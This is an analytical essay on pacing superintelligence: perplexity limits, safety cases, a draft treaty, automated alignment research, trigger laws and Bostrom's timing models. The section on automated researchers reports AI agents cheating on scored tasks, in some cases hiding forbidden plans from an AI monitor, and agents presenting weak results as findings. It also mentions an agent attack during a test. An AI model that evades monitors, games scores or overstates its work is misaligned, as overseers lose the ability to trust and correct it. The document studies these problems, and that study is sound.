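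and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he also released some of OpenAI's internal scores, although they help competitors judge the company's progress. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token rises from 37%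 at 0.99 to about 50% at 0.70.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach a milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out. The Vanguard USA found no report that any other developer had agreed.

Companies cannot directly compare their models' log-perplexity scores, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, but one company's software splits the page into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 125. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.80 per token, the second's is 0.64. The second model would seem to have passed OpenAI's 0.68-to-0.70 window, although it predicts the page no better than the first. Scoring models per character of text would solve that problem.

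The choice of text is harder to standardise. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors for testing, and two models could rank differently on another company's code. A neutral organisation could keep a secret set of new texts and test every company's models on it, but the results would still depend on whether the set was mostly code, mathematics or ordinary prose.

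Perplexity also misses important kinds of progress. Pachocki acknowledges in Mint's *Explained* that letting a model reason in writing makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at an agreed perplexity limit and keep making the same underlying model more capable through better reasoning. It is also unknown how low perplexity can go. As models approach the minimum, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence, so a threshold set slightly too low could allow a large jump.

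*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with a better perplexity score can give fewer correct answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. One gets nine right and is always 60% confident in its answer. The other gets eight right and is always 80% confident. The less accurate model has the lower, and therefore better, perplexity (1.65 compared with 1.74) because the measure also rewards confidence in correct answers.

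An advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that a perplexity limit would catch many of the gains from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would miss. A METR commentator argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that much of the recent acceleration comes from these gains.

Perplexity is less suitable for OpenAI's other aim of setting limits relative to human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next token better than people did, although they were far less intelligent than people in most other ways. Governments would need other tests to judge how far a model exceeded human ability.

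### The dispute over safety cases

Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's thresholds both depend on someone judging whether safeguards are good enough. The AI Futures Project describes a strict version of this, which it calls "safety-case-based pacing". A company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it fails, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

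In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the best system, if governments could run it well, would limit how much risk companies could take. Regulators might, for example, require companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods, even much less efficient ones. The choice of limit matters a lot, since a risk of 1% every month adds up to about 11% over a year.

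By November the group was arguing against relying on safety cases for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes two main objections. The first is that blocking dangerous models one at a time may start too late and overlooks dangers from the research itself, since thieves could steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous. The second is that approval could become a formality, because nobody can yet show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe.

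Westover adds that promising to stop at some unknown future date does less to persuade a company's rivals than slowing down now. He also worries that companies would release fewer models and avoid informative tests, which would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do. As a stopgap, he prefers a rule that a regulator can check without judging a model's safety, such as a six-month waiting period or a limit on research compute.

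Westover and his colleagues already said in August that safety cases would need more preparation, so they have not reversed their view. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, despite the difficult judgements involved, because he does not trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

Safety cases have an advantage over fixed rules, which slow harmless and dangerous models alike. One of Westover's minor objections is that safety cases might pause AI for too long, but his own stopgap could too, since one version would cut compute for AI research to zero. His point about timing is stronger, because regulators could estimate in advance roughly how much time a six-month wait or a 15% cap would add, but they cannot do so for a safety case until they know what standard the auditors will apply.

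Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, combine the two approaches. They would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid slowing AI before there was evidence of danger, but it would add no time before then. It would also work only if the government could detect the danger promptly. The group is not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

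### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It is one version of Plan S, which Larsen considers a serious competitor to Plan A. People could keep using existing AI products, but the treaty would restrict AI development in three ways.

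- **Compute limits.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Developers would have to declare smaller runs above 10²² and let inspectors monitor them.
- **Monitoring.** Governments would track the production and sale of AI chips. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could check its use.
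- **Research restrictions.** Member countries would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This would include work on more efficient training methods.

Outside analysts estimate that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many calculations as the treaty's main limit of 10²⁴, so the treaty would keep new training runs well below the scale reached in 2023. The monitoring threshold is low enough to make the limit hard to evade with a few unregistered chips. Sixteen H100s, running at a realistic 40% of their maximum speed, would need about five years to reach the limit.

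The compute limit would lose its effect if training methods kept improving. Suppose the most capable model of 2026 took 1,000 times as much compute as the treaty allows. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third every year, a developer could build an equally capable model within the limit after a little over six years. If it fell to a tenth every year, the developer could do so after three. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training runs, although a ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips.

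The treaty has no fixed end date, and members would keep the restrictions until developers could proceed without the dangers it is meant to prevent. According to the proposal, the treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it in 2025, but further advances in AI could make it less effective. The proposal also acknowledges that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

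## Could institutions prepare faster instead?

Governments could try to prepare faster instead of delaying superintelligence. AI can already speed up some safety research, and legislators can pass laws now that take effect only if a danger appears. But computing power does not make rival governments trust each other sooner, and the AI that helps safety researchers also helps their colleagues build more capable models.

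The case for faster preparation is still strong. A delay works only if rivals accept it or a government can force them to, whereas anyone can start preparing alone. Preparation is also useful no matter when superintelligence arrives. Above all, AI may soon enormously increase the supply of skilled labour. A safety team that cannot find 100 more good researchers might soon be able to rent AI systems that do equivalent work for a few dollars an hour. If that let the team do five years of research in one, the time needed would fall by four years. No measure that American companies or legislators could adopt alone is likely to delay superintelligence by that much.

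Preparation could speed up in three ways.

- AI could do much of the safety research.
- AI could help officials to forecast, draft, negotiate and inspect.
- Legislators and diplomats could finish the legal work before they need it.

### What can wait for better AI

If AI will soon be much better at solving problems, working on most of them now may seem pointless. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a strong version of this objection, which holds that only alignment deserves attention today. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no other preparation would matter, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems for us.

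They accept the argument for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search far faster, and they expect nanotechnology to come late enough that most of the work on governing it can wait.

The argument fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. The group would then control any superintelligence that other people had hoped to ask for help.

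Other problems arrive late, but the chance to deal with them ends early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons.

- **Precedents.** Governments are settling norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later.
- **Slow-changing people and institutions.** Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and officials need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it.
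- **Uncertainty about who will win.** The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

Countries have good reason to negotiate early, while they are uncertain who will win, but a promise made then is valuable only if it would still bind a country that had become far stronger than all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a commitment is very hard to make credible, though they think AI might help.

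### How well AI does alignment research

The most detailed evidence on automated safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models.

| Failure | What the model does |
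|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, against its own knowledge |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support |
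| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The automated researchers worked on one failure at a time.

1. Four AI agents surveyed the published research.
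2. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another AI read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The automated researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
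5. All five could see one another's results, and they kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed. For instance, a method that raised a model's test score from 60% to 90% would have closed three-quarters of the gap. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI could help align the next, although it covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying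 to fix.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Running an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150 an hour. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the AI's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so much of the difference in averages came from weak human entries.

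The contest was also uneven. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed and could not revise it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of five points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI finds promising methods and people refine them.

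The study appears on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its other title, which includes "Well-characterized", is more accurate, because an automated researcher can practise only on failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Developers may not have the right measurements. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced the behaviour behind the July attack, found that current alignment tests do not cover most of it.

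### Who checks the work?

The closest independent test used the same model on harder questions and got much worse results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days for each and $3,000 of AI use. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring two and one out of six overall.

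The agents tried their ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for AI use unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue elsewhere that AI is a normal technology. Companies have since released stronger models. But Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, so the difference in results probably comes from the kind of task. The model improved a score when it was given one as a target, but it struggled when it had to decide what would count as a good answer.

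Much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about the answer. Judging whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe to release is a fuzzy task, and people may get it wrong in consistent ways. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. This could happen without any AI trying to sabotage the work.

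Researchers can also make errors when they combine studies that are individually sound. If ten studies of a model each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, so producing ten times as many of them may add little safety.

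Checking research is still sometimes easier than doing it. Anyone can rerun a test of sycophancy in minutes, and automated researchers could do much of the experimental work while people focus on judging what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an AI to hide errors in research, then measuring how many of the errors human reviewers can find with help from AI assistants. If reviewers found nearly all of them, it would be reasonable to hand more of the work to AI.

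Human review seems to be falling behind. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

One proposal is for independent auditors to pick pieces of a company's research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If the staff could not explain a piece, work on it would stop until they could. This would help people keep control but limit how fast a company could move. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* would add another delay by treating every safety result as provisional until other teams had tried hard to break it.

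The automated researchers also need monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the AI resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts produced a winning method. The monitor caught them largely because the AI wrote down its intentions, which later models may not do.

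### AI tools for officials

Governments could use AI for some of their own work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI forecasters, policy advisers and tutors for politicians, along with "AI diplomats" that look for deals between rivals. An AI diplomat could have an unusual advantage because its operators can erase its memory. Each side could tell its AI diplomat, in confidence, the worst terms it would accept. The diplomats would compare these terms, report any deal that suited both sides and delete everything else.

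In the test ban talks described earlier, the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. If both would privately have settled for five, AI delegates could have discovered that in an afternoon. If the Americans needed at least six and the Soviets would never allow more than three, no negotiator could have helped. Each government would also have to believe that the delegates were not leaking its secrets or favouring the country that built them, and would probably want years of testing first.

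Inspection is a more promising use of AI. The job logs needed to enforce a cap on research compute would be far too long for human auditors to read. AI could search the logs for suspicious patterns and send people the few cases that needed judgement. A company might use its own AI to make forbidden work look ordinary, so inspectors would still need surprise visits and other sources of information.

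Officials must also be able to use the tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing procurement and secrecy rules takes time, but governments can change them before the best tools exist. Better advice may still have little effect, since politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty even when impartial experts are available.

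Faster work at one stage can also overload the next. Amodei expects AI to find many more promising drugs, but approval typically takes seven to eight years, and he warns that the extra applications could overwhelm the system. He wants drug regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some trials. AI regulators could likewise decide now what an automated inspection would have to demonstrate before they relied on it.

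### Laws that wait for a trigger

Much of the delay in an emergency comes from work that people could have done beforehand. Legislators can write a trigger clause, which brings a rule into force when a stated event happens. They can also give an agency standby powers, which it may use only under set conditions. Diplomats can negotiate a text in advance and leave the final decision for later.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a trigger of this kind. Any country in the deal could complain that Iran was breaking it, and United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later without anyone having to draft anything or win a new vote. But Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that a trigger cannot force countries to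 cooperate once they no longer want to.

The Montreal Protocol gives its members a standby power to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, by a vote that binds all of them. Adding new chemicals requires ratification. Members did both in June 1990, and the tighter limits took effect after about eight months and the additions after 25. An AI treaty could let its members lower a compute limit by the same kind of vote. Domestic law could also include a standby power, as in Amodei's proposal to let an agency lengthen the waiting period.

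An AI trigger is harder to define than a chemical limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that the intelligence explosion has begun once AI does, for example, half the work of machine learning researchers. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90%. A 50% trigger would therefore already have been met if collaboration counted, but would have been some way off if only the work Claude led counted.

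Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey in which 25 AI researchers doubted that anyone could define a good red line for automated research. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. A legislature could combine several measures or let an agency use its judgement, but discretion makes a rule easier to challenge and gives officials more power that they could abuse.

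Even an imperfect trigger could save a lot of time. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the company had 69 days of warning, too few to pass a new law. A rule that took effect within 30 days would leave at least 39 days to use it.

Governments still have to pass the standby law or sign the treaty before it can take effect. Politicians may find a conditional rule easier to accept, since it imposes little burden if the danger never appears. MIRI drafted a treaty without any government's help, but governments have not negotiated over it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of rival companies soon backed him, while Trump rejected the idea and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Faster drafting would not have resolved those governments' disagreement about who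 would gain from a slowdown.

### The stages that remain

When AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest soon accounts for nearly all the time. If a process takes *T* months and AI makes a share *f* of it *k* times faster, the new total is

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f* / *k*)

Suppose it takes 40 months to put a treaty into operation, and ten of those are spent on drafting. If AI made drafting ten times faster, the whole process would still take 31 months, and even with instant drafting it would take 30.

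The table divides the other 30 months into invented but plausible stages, and assumes that each stage starts when the one before it ends.

| Stage | Today | AI drafts ten times faster | AI also halves technical work | All but consent finished in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 10 months | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical standards and monitoring equipment | 8 months | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Recruiting and training inspectors | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 0 |
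| Negotiation, votes and ratification | 14 months | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Total after the decision to act | 40 months | 31 | 27 | 14 |

In this example, starting early saves more time than using AI does. The work still takes as long, so governments would have to pay for equipment and inspectors before they were sure of needing them.

AI also changes the time available. Suppose superintelligence is 48 months away at the current speed of research. The 40-month treaty would be ready eight months early. If AI then doubles the speed of capabilities research, only 24 months are left, and the treaty would be seven months late even though it now takes 31 months instead of 40.

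Safety research must also finish before superintelligence arrives, though it can speed up more than treaty negotiations can. If safety research needs six years at today's pace and superintelligence is four years away, doubling the speed of both safety and capabilities research leaves three years of safety work and two years to do it in. To finish in time, safety research would have to speed up at least one and a half times as much as capabilities research. Chen and colleagues worry that capabilities research will speed up more, because some failures appear only after an AI has worked for days, while developers can measure gains in capability more quickly. A company could give safety teams more of its chips, but taking them from capabilities research would also slow its progress towards superintelligence.

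AI can greatly shorten work whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as fixing a known fault or searching inspection records. Governments can also draft laws, set up chip registers and train inspectors in advance, at their normal speed. Neither approach helps much with judging whether an unfamiliar system is safe, or with gaining the consent of people who expect to lose from an agreement.

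Lifland expects the safety work to need many years of slowdown even with AI's help. Amodei is more optimistic about alignment, but he also wants capabilities to improve more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse include slowing the intelligence explosion in their list of preparations. Better preparation can still greatly shorten the delay a government needs. With 24 months available, the treaty in the table would need seven more months if AI helped only with drafting, and none if everything except consent was ready.

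## What does delay cost?

Faster preparation can shorten a delay, but if superintelligence would cure diseases and make people richer, any remaining delay means that some people die who would have lived and others stay poor for longer. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. How much these deaths weigh against delay depends on how many of them superintelligence would prevent, how likely it is to kill everyone instead, and whether we count people who do not yet exist.

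### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up. An operation could kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make sense, but the patient could die in the meantime. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

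The comparison works best if only people who already exist matter. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway, and he calculates the effects on people alive today. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about 8.2 billion people, but the loss of all later generations adds nothing. He wants to work out what follows from the view and doesn't claim that it is correct. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

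### Two break-even calculations

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

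(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. The model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone immediately, that every year of life is equally valuable, and that there will be no second chance to launch. If success added only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the limit would fall to 33%.

Another way to measure the cost is to count lives, and to compare launching now with launching a year later. Waiting costs at most 62 million lives. If the extra year lowers the risk of extinction by *y*, it saves *y* × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

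*y* = 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%

A year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. This calculation assumes that superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, that a death at 90 counts as much as a death at nine, that future generations don't count, and that the delay does no other harm.

The answers are so far apart mainly because they compare launching now with different alternatives. The 97% is the highest risk worth taking if the only other option is never to build superintelligence. The 0.76 points is the drop in risk that would justify waiting one more year. Suppose the risk is 20% today and would be 18% in a year. Launching now is better than never launching, since 20% is well below 97%, but waiting a year is better still, because the risk would fall by more than 0.76 points.

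Counting life-years instead of lives makes much less difference. People who die during the wait and people who die because the launch went wrong both lose a chance at about 1,400 years, so that figure largely cancels out. The chance of failure does matter, because an early launch saves people only if it succeeds. If half of all launches would fail, the break-even improvement is halved, to 0.38 points.

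The table applies the simpler 0.76-point version to delays discussed earlier.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (Anthropic's postponed training run) | 0.5 million | 0.006 points |
| 2 months (roughly, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days) | 10 million | 0.13 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| 10 years (Plan A) | 620 million | 7.6 points |

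Kokotajlo's figures imply that Plan A would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 35 percentage points, so on his estimates even a decade of delay easily passes this test. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% could not justify a single year, because a one-year delay would have to remove at least 0.76 points of risk. People who seem to disagree about how much harm delay does may instead disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

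### How long it is worth waiting

Bostrom's next model lets the launch happen at any time, while safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which that chance declines. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

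*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second is the share of people still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number.

In the model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because researchers finish most of the work sooner. If it falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. The best wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

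Bostrom then adds three complications.

- **Discounting.** People may care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best launch date usually moves later. This seems backwards for impatient people, but discounting shrinks the distant centuries that a successful launch would add much more than it shrinks the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy.
- **Quality of life.** If life after a successful launch is twice as good, waiting for it costs more, and the best date moves earlier.
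- **Diminishing returns.** An extra decade may be worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. With the value Bostrom takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. The best date moves later again.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

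| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last model, a risk that starts at 50% is still about 21% at the recommended launch, higher than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette.

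The acceptable risk is so high partly because the model includes only mild risk aversion. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between dying at once and doubling their remaining years. With his diminishing returns (and no discounting), a person would refuse that flip but accept one that tripled their remaining years, though many real people would refuse that too.

The model also overstates how deadly waiting is. A constant risk of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual 0.76%. The average person has about 40 years left, but relatively few of the deaths come soon because most people are not old. Using 0.76% in the formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years. The right figure is somewhere in between, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged.

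Even with Bostrom's death rate, waiting longer than the recommended time lowers life expectancy only a little. In the 9.4-year case, waiting 16 years would lower it by about 5%, while the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 9%. Someone who cares even slightly about anything besides their own lifespan, such as whether humanity survives, might happily accept that loss.

Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, so it is a guess in all these models. But the models can be run with the rates that advocates of delay seem to believe in. Kokotajlo's figures imply a risk of at least 50% that halves about every six years. In Bostrom's basic model, that gives a wait of about nine years, close to Plan A's decade. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every two years, which is the slowest rate that fits Amodei's optimism, the wait is about three years. A person-affecting view is therefore compatible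 with the delays that people have proposed, and mainly rules out waiting decades to remove the last few percentage points of risk.

### Moving fast to AGI, then pausing

The pace of safety work may also vary. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can test AGI and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

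Suppose AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk, and 2.2 years if it would carry an 80% risk. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully.

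If developers could also speed up the five years before AGI, doing so would often be the best policy in the model. With a starting risk of 50%, the best policy would be to skip all five years and still pause for 1.3 years at the end. Everyone would get the benefits five years earlier, but the risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%.

The case for hurrying depends on how large the windfall would be, and Bostrom has no data on that. It also requires a system that is safe to keep in a laboratory while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch, so a pause just before deployment could start too late. Finally, somebody must be able to stop at the right moment, and a company with a lead of a few months may not have 1.3 years to spare. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

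He also considers a version with safety tests, in which nobody knows the true risk when AGI arrives. A dangerous system is more likely to fail each test, so the developer launches sooner after passes and later after failures. In the five-year scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios it leads to an earlier launch. Testing has no benefit if the developer ignores the results.

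### Whose lives, and whose consent?

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year and can wait for a safer launch, but a 90-year-old or a cancer patient probably can't. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose and more to gain from taking the risk. Bostrom concludes that policies giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. Many old people would accept a later date for their grandchildren's sake, but he points out that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

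In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to both the moral framework and the way Bostrom uses it. He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, whom he cares about, and that Bostrom measures people's welfare for them instead of asking what they want. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of human extinction they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, most would find the question absurd, and very few would answer 20%.

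Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and building superintelligence would be like operating on everyone. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a permanent ban. He says that leaving consent out "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset". A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objects that the analysis puts a utilitarian planner in charge of the patient's operation.

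In the comments, Bostrom agrees that his calculation misses some of people's preferences. He defends the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, like a group of members in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. Häggström anticipated this sort of defence and rejects it. He argues that if politicians or AI executives use the paper to justify hurrying, Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other.

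Bostrom's defence is fair as philosophy, where testing one assumption at a time is normal. It is much weaker as a defence of using the results to set policy, because the assumption he isolates largely determines the answer. The consent objection is also hard to answer. People who die during a delay did not agree to it either, but failing to rescue people with an unproven treatment is different from exposing them to a new danger. Few people appear to want to rush, since only 5% in the 2025 American poll wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

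The model also gives the same score to a 20% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 20% of people. Most people would consider a plan to kill 1.6 billion people monstrous, however much the survivors gained. The gamble is arguably worse, because humanity could recover from the certain loss but not from extinction. Someone who rejects the certain loss therefore needs a reason to accept the gamble. One possible reason is fairness, since in the gamble everyone would take the same risk and share the same fate.

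The model's worst outcome is also a quick death for everyone, which leaves out futures that people would consider worse, such as permanent rule by a cruel dictator. There is an error in the other direction too, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than the chance of extinction that the model uses.

### If future generations count

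More than 20 years earlier, Bostrom had analysed delay on the opposite assumption in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that if people could settle our local group of galaxy clusters, each second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a one-point cut in risk is worth 1% of that, or 10 million years.

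If only people alive today count, the same one-point cut justifies a delay of about 16 months. The choice of whose lives to count changes the answer more than any disagreement about medicine or safety research does.

The two papers are consistent with each other. The 2003 paper already said that people who hold a person-affecting view should put more weight on speed, because they want today's population to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper works out the person-affecting case in detail. Bostrom has not published an equivalent calculation for future generations.

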